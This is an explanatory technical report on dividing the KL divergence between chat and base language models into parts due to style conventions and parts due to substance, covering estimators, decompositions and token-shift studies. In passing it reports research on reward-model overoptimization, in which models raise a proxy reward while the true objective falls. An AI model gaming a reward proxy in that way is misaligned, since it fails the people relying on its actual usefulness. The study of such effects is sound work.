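# How much of the KL divergence between chat and base language models comes from templates, formatting, refusal phrases and AI-identity statements

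## What KL divergence from a base model measures, and why it is read as optimization

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A language model defines a probability distribution over text, so researchers can compute the divergence between two models, often a chat model and the base model it was trained from. A large value means that the chat model regularly produces text that the base model would rarely produce. Some researchers also treat the value as the amount of optimization that training has applied. How far that reading holds depends on what the training changed, because a model moves away from its base both when it gets better at solving hard problems and when it merely starts opening every reply with "Certainly!"

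### Base models and chat models

Language models work on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities form the *next-token distribution*. Software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is therefore the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on.

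Developers train a *base model* only to predict text in a very large collection of documents, so it continues documents well but answers questions poorly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training chat models, compares how a base model and a chat model continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on that base, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models get the fact right, but nearly all the text around it differs.

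Getting from one to the other takes several stages of training. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare responses, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences as a score, and reinforcement learning then shifts the language model toward responses that score higher. Many recent recipes add *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), where the score comes from a check, for example whether a mathematical answer is correct. Lambert describes SFT as teaching format and the basics of following instructions, and the preference stage as largely about style. On that description one would expect conventions to make up a good part of the divergence. (Lambert also objects to people who dismiss RLHF as "just style", since good RLHF raises scores on popular evaluations too.)

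### The divergence and its unit

Write P for the chat model, Q for the base model and y for a response to some prompt. Then

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(y) ln [P(y) / Q(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible responses. In words: take a response from the chat model, work out how many times likelier it is under the chat model than under the base model, take the logarithm, and average over many such responses. Nobody can sum over every possible response, so in practice researchers sample from the chat model, score the samples with both models and average the difference in log probability. The result is usually an average over prompts as well.

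The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise. It is infinite if P can produce something to which Q gives zero probability, a case that the formal definition in *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) explicitly includes. Language models normally give every token a nonzero probability, so the divergence is finite, but it can still be large.

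With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. One nat corresponds to a factor of e (about 2.7) in probability, and ten nats to a factor of about 22,000. Because the logarithm turns a product into a sum, the log ratio for a response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens. Totals therefore grow with length. A response of 300 tokens at an average of 0.1 nats per token comes to 30 nats, so a figure means little unless it is labelled as per token or per response. A few tokens can also dominate a total. A token with probability 0.9 under the chat model and 0.001 under the base model adds 6.8 nats each time it appears.

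KL divergence also depends on direction. KL(P||Q) averages over what the chat model writes, and it is large when the chat model often writes text that is improbable under the base model, such as the stock opening phrase. KL(Q||P) averages over what the base model writes, and it is large when the chat model almost never does something the base model does often, such as rambling about the Gregorian calendar. Writers on RLHF often call KL(P||Q) the "reverse" KL and use it to penalize a model for drifting. In this report, KL divergence means KL(P||Q) unless stated otherwise.

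KL divergence is not a mathematical distance, although people who train models often call it "KL distance". It is asymmetric and does not obey the triangle inequality. So adding the divergence between the base and SFT models to the divergence between the SFT and final models does not generally give the divergence between the base and final models.

### Optimization as hitting a small target

Much of the intuition for reading KL divergence as *optimization* is older than chat models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, set it out in an October 2008 blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power*. His proposal requires a preference ordering over outcomes and a measure over the space of outcomes, which describes how probable each would be if nothing were optimizing. He then finds what share of the space ranks at least as high as the outcome that occurred. The smaller the share, the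 smaller the target the process has hit. Yudkowsky defines optimization power in bits as the base-two logarithm of one over that share. A one-in-a-million outcome scores about 20 bits (13.8 nats), and a one-in-a-trillion outcome about 40 bits.

For a chat model, the natural choice for the second ingredient is the base model. If only one base-model response in a million is as good as the chat model's response, the chat model has hit a one-in-a-million target.

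The measure does not account for effort. A commenter under the post complained that it ignores the number of trials, and others have since distinguished the *power* of a process, visible in its results, from the effort of its search. Yudkowsky himself gives a caveat that matters more here. If a coin always comes up heads, we can just say so, without supposing that it wants to. A long run of heads is extremely improbable for a fair coin, but that alone is no reason to talk about goals.

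KL divergence measures how much a model's output distribution differs from the base model's, but its formula doesn't rank outputs as better or worse. For example, always keeping the best of a hundred responses drawn from a base model gives exactly the same KL divergence from that model as always keeping the worst, assuming no ties.

### What the two measures have in common

Even without a ranking, KL does constrain optimization, through an inequality that holds for any set of outcomes whatever. Choose a set, say all responses that solve a given problem. Let q be the probability that the base model lands in it and p the probability that the chat model does. Then

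KL(P||Q) ≥ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The right-hand side is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. The inequality holds because recording only whether each response is in the set discards information, which can never make two distributions easier to tell apart (the *data-processing inequality*). *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization* (2026), a mathematics paper on an unrelated problem, derives a weaker form that is easier to read, in which KL is at least p ln(1/q) − ln 2. Roughly, the minimum KL needed to hit the set with probability p is p times ln(1/q), which measures how small the set is on a logarithmic scale.

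Suppose good answers make up one millionth of what the base model would write. A chat model that gives a good answer 90% of the time must have a KL divergence of at least 12.1 nats from the base model, and one that always does must have at least 13.8. A chat model that gives a good answer 1% of the time, ten thousand times as often as the base model, can have a divergence as low as 0.08 nats. Reliable optimization toward a rare target therefore requires a large KL, but occasional success and changes confined to a few decisive tokens do not, so a small KL can accompany harmful behavior.

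The KL divergence of the chat model P from the base model Q is exactly −ln q, where q is the base model's probability of landing in the set, when P is Q *conditioned* on the set. This means that the chat model always lands in the set and keeps the base model's relative probabilities inside it. *Lower tails via relative entropy* (2021) starts its proof from this identity. If the set consists of everything above some rank, KL matches the percentile measure, which gives −ln q for a target of share q. (Yudkowsky's score for the individual outcomes averages one nat more, at least for a continuous ranking, because even an unselected random draw from Q scores one nat on average.) Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao had this conditioning case in view in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) when they wrote that the KL divergence "measures how much optimization we have done". Their example was someone who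 keeps sampling until a result falls in a chosen subset.

However, the identity holds for any subset. Let the subset be responses that begin with a particular greeting, and suppose the base model uses that greeting once in 22,000 responses. A chat model that always begins with the greeting, and then continues exactly as the base model would, has a KL divergence of 10 nats from the base model, even if none of its answers are better.

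If the developers wanted the greeting, the 10 nats do measure optimization for the greeting, and Yudkowsky's measure would give much the same result with a ranking that puts greetings first. But they don't measure how strongly the model is optimized for anything else, such as correct answers, persuasion or completing a task, which is usually what people have in mind when they cite a large KL. Large optimization implies large KL, but nothing about optimization follows from a large KL until someone specifies the outcomes.

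### Best-of-n, where KL does follow a ranking

KL and selection by rank correspond almost perfectly in *best-of-n sampling*, where one draws n responses from a reference model, scores each with a reward model and keeps the highest. The formula for its KL is worth deriving because many papers use it.

Give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of reference responses that it beats. Assume that scores vary continuously, without ties. Under the reference model u is then uniform. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the selected responses. That equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u, and the average of ln u is −1/n. So the divergence is

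ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For some years, researchers treated this formula as exact for language models. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is in general only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one of which the reward model prefers. As n grows, best-of-n returns the preferred output almost every time, and the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula overestimates the divergence because the same output can be drawn more than once, and duplicates add nothing to the selection.

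Repetition is rare when every individual response is improbable. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula overestimates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. This error is negligible for answers of several paragraphs at ordinary values of n, but it can be most of the figure for a yes-or-no answer or a stock sentence that the reference model already produces half the time. Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the formula is exact when each response has its own distinct score and the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution. That requires infinitely many possible responses, so the formula can only be approximate for a real model with a length limit.

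Mroueh also gives the bound for the opposite direction, n − 1 − ln n, and the contrast shows how much hangs on which model comes first:

| n | Bound on KL, averaged over the selected responses (nats) | Bound on KL, averaged over the reference model's responses (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 58.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 992 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 59,988 |

The values in the last column become very large because best-of-n almost never returns the low-ranked responses that the reference model often produces.

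Best-of-n makes it appealing to read KL divergence as an amount of selection, because picking the best of 60,000 samples gives a divergence of 10 nats. But a chat model 10 nats from its base model has not necessarily undergone that much selection. The always-greeting model of the previous section is also at 10 nats, and nobody would say it had undergone as much selection as a best-of-60,000 search.

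Mroueh's results on reward also give only an upper bound. If the scores of reference responses have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, with variance parameter σ², a new model's average reward can exceed the reference's by at most √(2σ²·KL), and the actual gain can be much smaller. Reward is also only a proxy for what people want. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare, some models reach arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the one they started from, even under a KL penalty. The paper's measurements of actual reward models were consistent with light tails, so the result is not evidence that existing chat models fail this way.

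### Reinforcement learning and the warning in Gao et al.

Chat models are mostly produced by reinforcement learning, which changes their weights, rather than by best-of-n sampling. The link between KL and ranking is looser for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n.

The link between KL divergence and optimization remains tight in one idealized case. The standard RLHF objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The model that maximizes this objective multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Its log ratio for any response is therefore the reward divided by β, minus a constant for the prompt, so all of the divergence comes from the reward. Some of it may still be formatting, because a reward model that favors bulleted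 lists will make them more likely. The derivation also requires the KL penalty, which some developers no longer use. In *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture that accompanies the textbook, Lambert names GLM-5 and the recent Kimi models among those whose recipes omit it.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens in practice. Using GPT-3 series models, they substituted a large "gold" reward model for human judges and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels. When they optimized against the proxies, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and eventually fell. *Within* either method, the gold score varied very predictably with KL. A curve fitted to best-of-n results up to about 6 nats correctly predicted the results at 10.

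Gao and colleagues concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between different methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and then to lower it, though the two methods looked much more alike when compared by proxy score. The researchers explain that best-of-n searches close to the starting model, so its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from where the last one ended, and without a penalty KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. They also note that some changes to a model are unrelated to the reward and raise KL without raising the proxy or gold score. Very small, well-aimed changes can alter behavior a great deal while adding little KL.

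These were small models by current standards (most of the runs used 1.2 billion parameters), but later work points the same way. Lambert still reports in 2026 that reinforcement learning reaches much higher KL than best-of-n. The lecture also shows a run in which OLMo-2-7B, an open model, was trained with reinforcement learning directly from its base version, without a penalty. Over about a million episodes its reward kept climbing, while its KL rose and then fluctuated. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), whose work Lambert summarizes, found that models trained by reinforcement learning end up with lower KL from the original model than models trained by SFT that perform equally well on the new task. In the same experiments, KL on the new task predicted very well how much the model had forgotten of its earlier skills (R² = 0.96, with the original model first in the divergence). So KL is a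 useful measure of how far a model has moved from the original.

All these RLHF results are even harder to apply to chat and base models because their reference was not a base model. Gao and colleagues had already fine-tuned every starting model on human demonstrations. Lambert and the theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) both describe the fine-tuned model as the normal reference for RLHF, and the theory text notes that it already encodes instruction-following behavior. Hilton and Gao's rule of thumb, that reinforcement learning could typically reach around 10 nats before the true objective began to suffer, therefore refers to distance from a model that could already hold a conversation. Divergence from the base model also includes whatever SFT contributed, such as turn-taking, layout and stock phrases. Best-of-n equivalents and rules of thumb in nats don't measure how large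 that contribution is.

The optimization reading depends on how much of the KL divergence between a chat model and its base model comes from conventions that don't serve any of the outcomes being ranked. If these conventions account for a few percent, the reading needs only a small correction, but if they account for most of it, a large KL may be little more than evidence that the model follows them. Measuring their share first requires a way to divide the total KL divergence.

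## How to divide the divergence between style and everything else

If a response's probability can be written as a product of factors, the divergence is exactly the sum of one part per factor. Splitting by position gives one part per token. These parts are easy to measure, but they aren't labeled as "style" or "answer". Splitting by feature gives one part for style and one for everything else, which is closer to what we want, but the size of the style part can depend on which of the two we count first.

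### The chain rule over positions

Write y<t for the tokens that come before position t. The log ratio for a response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens:

ln [P(y)/Q(y)] = Σ ln [P(yₜ | y<t) / Q(yₜ | y<t)], summed over positions t.

The KL divergence is the average of the left-hand side over responses from the chat model. Take a single term on the right and average it in two steps. Averaging over the next token, with the preceding text fixed, gives exactly the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions in that context. Averaging over the preceding text comes second, and that text also comes from the chat model, because the whole response does. Hence

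KL(P||Q) = Σ E [KL(P(· | y<t) || Q(· | y<t))], with each context y<t sampled from P.

The marker that ends a response counts as a token, and positions after it add nothing. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, use an equivalent form, in which every possible beginning of a response contributes its next-token KL times the probability that P writes that beginning. (*Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study of RLVR, proves the rule in an appendix.)

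Here is an invented example. A chat model opens 90% of its responses with "Certainly", and its base model opens 0.1% of them that way. Treat all other openings as a single alternative. The first position then contributes

0.9 ln(0.9/0.001) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.999) = 6.12 − 0.23 = 5.89 nats.

If the two models also differ in which other openings they prefer, the real figure is higher. Best-of-n sampling needs an n of at least about 980 to produce a KL divergence of 5.89 nats, according to an upper bound that Beirami and colleagues proved.

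The divergence after the opening depends on how the opening changes the base model's predictions. At the second position, both models condition on "Certainly", and a base model that would rarely have produced the word may still predict very well how such a text continues. A convention can therefore add a lot of divergence where it begins and almost none afterwards.

### Curves that do not add up to the KL

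Researchers often plot next-token divergence against position. The area under such a curve is the KL divergence only if the contexts are samples from the chat model.

Greedy outputs, in which the model takes its most likely token at every step, fail this condition because they supply only one context per position, leaving nothing to average over. Suppose the chat model begins 60% of its responses one way and 40% another, and the next-token KL at the second position is 0.1 nats after the more common opening and 2 nats after the other. The true second term is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.86 nats, but a greedy output always contains the more common opening, so the curve shows 0.1 nats. If the two KL values were swapped, the curve would show 2 nats, while the true term would be 1.24 nats.

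Sampling at a low temperature, which favors likely tokens, is a milder case. A researcher can define P as the chat model at temperature 0.7, but must then also use the probabilities at 0.7 in the formula.

If another model or a person wrote the text, the curve measures how much the two models' next-token predictions differ on that text. This can be useful. *Sparse but Critical*, for example, follows successive training checkpoints on the final checkpoint's outputs, so the text stays constant while the model changes. But the values on such a curve are not terms in any earlier checkpoint's KL from the base model.

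In principle, one can correct for text the chat model didn't write by weighting each response by its probability under the chat model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Amini and colleagues give the formula. In practice, this works poorly for long responses because a few samples get nearly all the weight. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) identifies this as the weakness of unbiased estimates of sequence-level KL from another policy's text. For a chat model 30 nats from its base, one would need roughly e³⁰ (about ten trillion) base-model responses to find any typical of the chat model.

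Response length introduces a smaller error. Averaging the KL at each position over only the responses that reach that position, then summing, overstates the total, because finished responses should count as zeros. For example, if 20% of responses reach position 400 and their average next-token KL there is 0.1 nats, that position adds 0.02 nats to the total.

### Estimating the terms

Even with the right contexts, the divergence at each position can be computed in two ways. The estimate that takes less compute uses only the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for the token the chat model sampled. The alternative sums over the whole vocabulary, which gives the exact next-token KL for that context, though the context itself is still a random sample.

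In the "Certainly" example, the sampled-token estimate for the first position is 6.80 nats when the response opens with "Certainly" and −2.30 nats when it does not. The estimate is correct on average, but its mean over a hundred responses still has a standard error of 0.27 nats. Using the full distribution gives 5.89 nats every time, because the only context at the first position is the prompt.

Amini and colleagues prove that both estimates are unbiased, that the one from full distributions never has the higher variance, and that it can never be negative. They also tested the estimates on a GPT-2 model that had learned to write movie reviews, before and after further training toward positive ones. With 512 prompts and 4,000 samples for each, the divergence came to 6.76 nats. At one sample per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the sampled-token estimate and 0.11 for the full-distribution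 estimate. At ten samples it was 0.05 and 0.03. That is roughly the improvement one would get from doubling the number of samples, so it's useful but not dramatic. Full distributions remove the luck of the next token, but not the luck of which contexts the sampled responses reach. (GPT-2 dates from 2019, but the proofs don't depend on the model.)

The extra running time is small because a language model computes the whole next-token distribution anyway, but storing the distributions is harder. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 300-token response has 38 million probabilities per model. *KDRL* (2025), which trains one model to imitate another, keeps only the most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities, which changes the quantity slightly. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) avoids that bias by computing the exact sum over the most likely tokens and drawing one extra token to represent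 the rest. For KL(P||Q), the most likely tokens have to be chosen using the chat model's probabilities, because a list based on the base model's could omit "Certainly".

Training software often uses two other formulas, which John Schulman of OpenAI popularized. Where r is the log ratio of the sampled text, k2 is r²/2 and k3 is r + e⁻ʳ − 1; the plain log ratio is k1. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) sets them side by side with the full sum. Applied to the opening word, they give the following values in nats:

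| Estimate | Response opens with "Certainly" | Response opens otherwise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1, the log ratio | 6.80 | −2.30 | 5.89 |
| k2, half its square | 23.1 | 2.6 | 21.1 |
| k3, with a correction term | 5.80 | 6.69 | 5.89 |
| Full distribution | 5.89 | 5.89 | 5.89 |

The k2 figure is more than three times too large. The formula approximates KL only when the two distributions are nearly equal, as *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) notes. This is a reasonable assumption for consecutive steps of a training run, but not for a chat model and its base.

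The k3 estimate is very accurate here, and *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) also found that it had a lower error than the plain log ratio. Amini and colleagues found the opposite: at one sample per prompt, k3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The results probably differ because of how rare the base model's favorite text has become. If the chat model opens with "Certainly" 99.99% of the time, the true value is 6.91, but k3 gives 5.91 in 9,999 responses out of 10,000 and almost 10,000 in the remaining one. An estimate from a few hundred responses will almost always be one nat too low, with no sign that anything is wrong. Amini and colleagues describe such rare samples in their data (negative reviews, which the original model often wrote), but attribute the bias to numerical instability in the correction term. k3 is therefore a poor choice for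 chat models with strict conventions.

### The split by feature

Let S stand for the style of a response, meaning the conventions it follows, and C for its content, meaning what it tells the user or does for them. The probability of a combination is the probability of the style times the probability of the content given that style. Taking log ratios and averaging over chat-model responses, as before, gives

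KL(S, C) = KL(S) + E [KL(C given S)].

One can just as well start from the content:

KL(S, C) = KL(C) + E [KL(S given C)].

Each part is a KL divergence or an average of KL divergences, so none can be negative. If two responses can share both style and content and still differ in wording, the full divergence has a further part for wording given both. The averages are over the chat model's styles or contents, so each conditional part depends on how often the chat model produces each style or content. In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) chose KL for attributing changes in data to their causes because it adds up in this way. They concede that this dependence on a reference distribution, which they saw no way to avoid, slightly spoils the addition.

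Jung, Park and colleagues (2026), in *HIPLEX*, put the split to work in speech models that listen and talk at the same time. Every 80 milliseconds such a model produces a text token, which is either one of two padding tokens or a piece of actual content. Jung and colleagues treat this as a choice of whether to emit content, followed by a choice of which content. The KL divergence from a reference model is then the divergence of the first choice plus the divergence of the second, weighted by the probability of emitting content at all. In a numerical check the two sides agreed to within a millionth. (They also warn that a training penalty that puts different weights on the two parts no longer equals the full KL.)

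Back to the model that likes "Certainly". Suppose its training also changed something of substance: faced with two methods, the base model picks the right one half the time and the chat model 95% of the time. This adds

0.95 ln(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.5) = 0.49 nats.

If the opening and the choice of method are independent in both models, the total divergence is the sum of the two parts, 6.39 nats, and the opening accounts for about 92% of it. Most users would rank the change in method above the change in opening.

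The opening adds so much divergence because the base model hardly ever used it, whereas it already chose the right method half the time. If the base model had found the right method only once in a thousand attempts, raising that rate to 95% would have added 6.36 nats, more than the opening. Style's share of the divergence will therefore tend to be large on easy questions and can be small on hard ones.

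### Which part comes first

The last calculation was easy because it assumed that style and content are independent, which is rarely plausible. A base model imitates documents, and in documents style and content are correlated. For example, a numbered list and a complete answer are both more likely to come from a manual than from a chat-room argument.

Consider another invented pair of models. Each response either contains a list or doesn't, and either answers the question completely or doesn't.

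| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| List, complete answer | 8% | 72% |
| List, incomplete answer | 2% | 8% |
| No list, complete answer | 12% | 8% |
| No list, incomplete answer | 78% | 12% |

Counting either style or content first is a correct way to divide the total divergence of 1.44 nats, but style's share depends on the order. Lists went from 10% to 80% of responses, which on its own gives 1.36 nats and leaves 0.07 for completeness, so style accounts for 95% of the divergence when it is counted first. Complete answers went from 20% to 80%, which on its own gives 0.83 nats and leaves 0.60 for lists, so style accounts for 42% when content is counted first.

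In the style-first split, 0.07 nats is the divergence that remains after reweighting the base model's responses so that 80% contain lists, while keeping the mix of complete and incomplete answers within each format unchanged. This reweighting also raises the share of complete answers from 20% to 67%, because the base model's lists usually came with complete answers, so the split attributes some of the change in substance to style. In general, when two variables are dependent, changing the distribution of one can shift the distribution of the other. *Effects of Distributional Biases on Gradient-Based Causal Discovery* (2025) proves that the induced shift, measured in KL, can't exceed the original one.

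The gap can also run in the opposite direction. Suppose both models use lists in half of their responses, and half of each model's answers consist of steps. The base model uses lists at random, while the chat model uses them exactly when the answer consists of steps. The rates of lists and steps are the same in both models, so each has zero divergence on its own, but the total divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Style accounts for none of it when counted first and all of it when counted last. The chat model has learned when a list is appropriate, and this does not clearly belong to either style or everything else.

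Budhathoki and colleagues order the components using a causal graph, which specifies what influences what, so that causes come before effects. There is no agreed graph for chat responses. A plan to give five steps can produce a numbered list, but a list already under way can also lead the model to add a fifth step that the answer didn't need. Where the order is arbitrary, they average each component's contribution over all orders, which gives its *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory. For the lists and complete answers above, this assigns 0.98 nats, or 68%, to style. Averaging is a fair way to produce one number, but it is more informative to report that style's share ranges from 42% to 95% depending on the order.

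Better tools for separating style from content do not remove the difficulty either. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) proves that a pair of encoders can separate the two perfectly under certain conditions, including that style and content are independent. But if they are independent in both models, the order doesn't matter even without the encoders.

### A lower bound from a classifier

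A style can involve dozens of habits at once, and nobody can list the probability of every combination under both models. A classifier offers a way around this. Train it to tell chat responses from base responses using style features only, such as counts of headings, bullets and bold words. Let a be the share of chat responses that it labels as chat (the true positive rate) and b the share of base responses that it mislabels as chat (the false positive rate). The earlier inequality for a set of outcomes, applied to the responses that the classifier labels as chat, then gives

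KL(P||Q) ≥ a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

Since the classifier saw only style, the right-hand side is also a lower bound on KL(S), the style-first part.

*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) uses the same step in a proof about memorization and gives a simpler bound, (1 − 2α) ln((1 − α)/α), for a classifier that errs at the same rate α on both kinds. The divergence is at least 1.76 nats if the error rate is 10%, 2.65 if it is 5%, 4.50 if it is 1% and 6.89 if it is 0.1%. Even an accuracy of 95% therefore establishes less than half the divergence of the single word "Certainly".

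Accuracy alone is the wrong thing to report. A detector that looks for "Certainly" has a = 0.9 and b = 0.001, and it recovers the full 5.89 nats for that word. A classifier with a = 0.999 and b = 0.1 has the same accuracy on an even mix of responses, 94.95%, but establishes only 2.29 nats. False positives weaken the bound because a ln(a/b) shrinks as b grows.

The bound has two limits. The first is that it applies to style only if the classifier's features are actually stylistic. *Style or Content?* (2026) calculates how much the content of training texts can reveal about their style. If k styles share a fraction α of their content, the content carries (1 − α) log₂ k bits about the style. With two sources and no shared content, that is one bit, enough to identify the source from content alone. The paper tests whether a style classifier has picked up content by checking whether its internal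 representation can still match the same passage across two translations. A supposed style classifier that has learned to recognize correct answers still gives a valid bound on the total KL, but not on the part due to style.

The second limit is sample size. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that without assumptions about the distributions, no method can use N samples of Q to guarantee, with high confidence, a lower bound on KL(P||Q) greater than ln N, even if P is known completely. Their proof compares Q with a mixture that draws from P one time in N and from Q otherwise. KL(P||mixture) is at most ln N, but with a probability of at least a quarter, N samples from the mixture will all come from Q. A method that gave a lower bound above ln N on Q would therefore give a false bound too often on the mixture.

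With a thousand base-model responses, a classifier can establish at most 6.9 nats of divergence, and with a million, at most 13.8. If the total is 30 nats and a classifier gives a lower bound of 6, style could account for anywhere from a fifth of the divergence to all of it. This limit does not apply to estimates from next-token distributions, which use the base model's probabilities rather than only samples. A classifier is most useful when those probabilities are unavailable, or for showing that style alone contributes at least a certain amount.

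### Why labels on tokens are unreliable

Many words can be either stylistic or substantive, which complicates the apparently simpler method of labeling each token in the responses as one or the other and adding up the divergence under each label. "Certainly" is a pleasantry before a recipe, but it's the whole answer to "Will this bridge carry a truck?" A "1" can open a list or be the solution to an equation. "However" may be a habit of phrasing, or it may introduce a correction of the model's own mistake.

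This is true even of very plain words. *Sparse but Critical* reports that "the" is among the most common words at positions where training changed the distribution a lot, although training changed the distribution very little at the great majority of its occurrences. It is also true of special tokens. In the speech models of Jung and colleagues, the padding token occurs both during silence and in the middle of speech, so you can't tell from the token whether the model is talking.

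Even with perfect labels, another problem would remain. Next-token KL is a property of a position, meaning a context and all the tokens that could follow it, not of the one token the model wrote. In the first calculation above, "Certainly" contributed 6.12 nats and the other openings −0.23, so sorting log ratios by the token written would attribute 104% of the divergence at that position to style and −4% to everything else.

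Two kinds of labeling divide the KL divergence into parts that are never negative and add up to the total. The first labels the context before looking at the next token. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) does this for artificial languages, in which a simple machine generates every string and its current state determines what may come next. The KL divergence then splits into sums of next-token KLs over chosen states. The second sorts the vocabulary into groups at each position and applies the split by feature there, as Jung and colleagues do with padding and content in speech models. These methods rely on the known states of the artificial languages and the fixed padding vocabulary of the speech models. Ordinary prose has neither, so a person or another model has to judge what the next word is for in each context, and style's share will vary with those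 judgments.

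## Which tokens shift between base and chat models

Finding the places where the base and chat models disagree, then looking at the words there, avoids having to decide in advance what counts as style. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) did this for three pairs of models with 7 billion parameters each. The models are now old, but later studies still use the method.

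### A census of positions

Lin and colleagues gave 1,000 prompts to each chat model and had it answer greedily. For every position in an answer, they gave the base model the preceding text and recorded where the chat model's token ranked among the base model's predictions. They called a position *unshifted* if the token ranked first, *marginal* if it ranked second or third, and *shifted* if it ranked lower. The conference version of the paper by Lin and colleagues gives these shares:

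| Base model and chat model | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |

The paper's text rounds the last column to "5%-7%", which is slightly low for the first pair. In a 300-token answer, Llama-2-7B-chat would choose a different token from the base model's first choice about 67 times, and about 23 of those tokens would be outside the base model's top three.

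"However", "cannot" and "To" are on all three lists of frequently shifted tokens. "Thank", "Hello" and "Great" are on the list for Llama-2-7B-chat. Words that carry facts were mostly unshifted. When the prompt asked for the smallest breed of dog, for instance, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" first, and the same went for the details of the dog's weight and length. Lin and colleagues concluded that chat training mainly teaches the language style of an AI assistant, while the knowledge comes from the base model. (They built a prompting method on this conclusion.)

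Lin and colleagues base their conclusion about style on reading the lists of shifted tokens. They give no rule for deciding whether a token is stylistic and no count of how many shifted positions are. Besides greetings and connectives, the lists include "programming", "information", "truth" and "secure", which could be stylistic or substantive. A fifth of the prompts came from collections of harmful or adversarial requests, so refusal words are probably more common in their data than in everyday use.

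The two models also received different inputs. The chat model got its official template, with a system prompt asking it to be helpful, respectful and "socially unbiased", while the base model got the question in a plain layout with no such request. Some of the shifts may therefore come from the system prompt rather than from training. The Llama-2-7B-chat list includes "soci", the fragment that begins "socially".

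The marker that ends a response tops all three lists. The base model's layout put questions and answers between rows of backticks, so it would probably have closed an answer with backticks instead of the marker. This difference occurs only once per response, so it affects a negligible share of positions, but it could be one of the largest single differences in nats.

### Share of positions and share of nats

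The census records ranks, and a rank says little about how much a position adds to the KL divergence.

An unshifted position can contribute much more to the KL divergence than a shifted one. If the base model gives its first choice a probability of only 5%, and the chat model gives the same token 95% and leaves the proportions among the others unchanged, the position contributes 2.65 nats, although it counts as agreement in the census. If the base model instead gives four possible tokens 26%, 25%, 25% and 24%, and the chat model swaps the first and last figures, the chat model's most likely token is the base model's fourth choice. The position counts as shifted, but it contributes less than 0.002 nats.

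A shifted position does guarantee some divergence when the chat model is confident. At least three tokens rank above a shifted token in the base model, so the base model's probability for it is at most 25%. If the chat model gives it 90%, the position must contribute at least

0.9 ln(0.9/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.75) = 0.95 nats.

The true figure can be far higher, because the census counts a token the same way whether the base model's probability for it is one in a thousand or one in a million.

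Lin and colleagues list the token probabilities at one position in an answer about who created Superman. After "two American comic book", the chat model gives "artists" 48% and "writers" 45%, while the base model gives "artists" 13% and "writers" 58%. These and the other listed probabilities give a KL divergence of about 0.44 nats. The position is only marginal, and the word is content by any ordinary standard. The difference hardly matters to the reader, because the chat model goes on to write "artists and writers".

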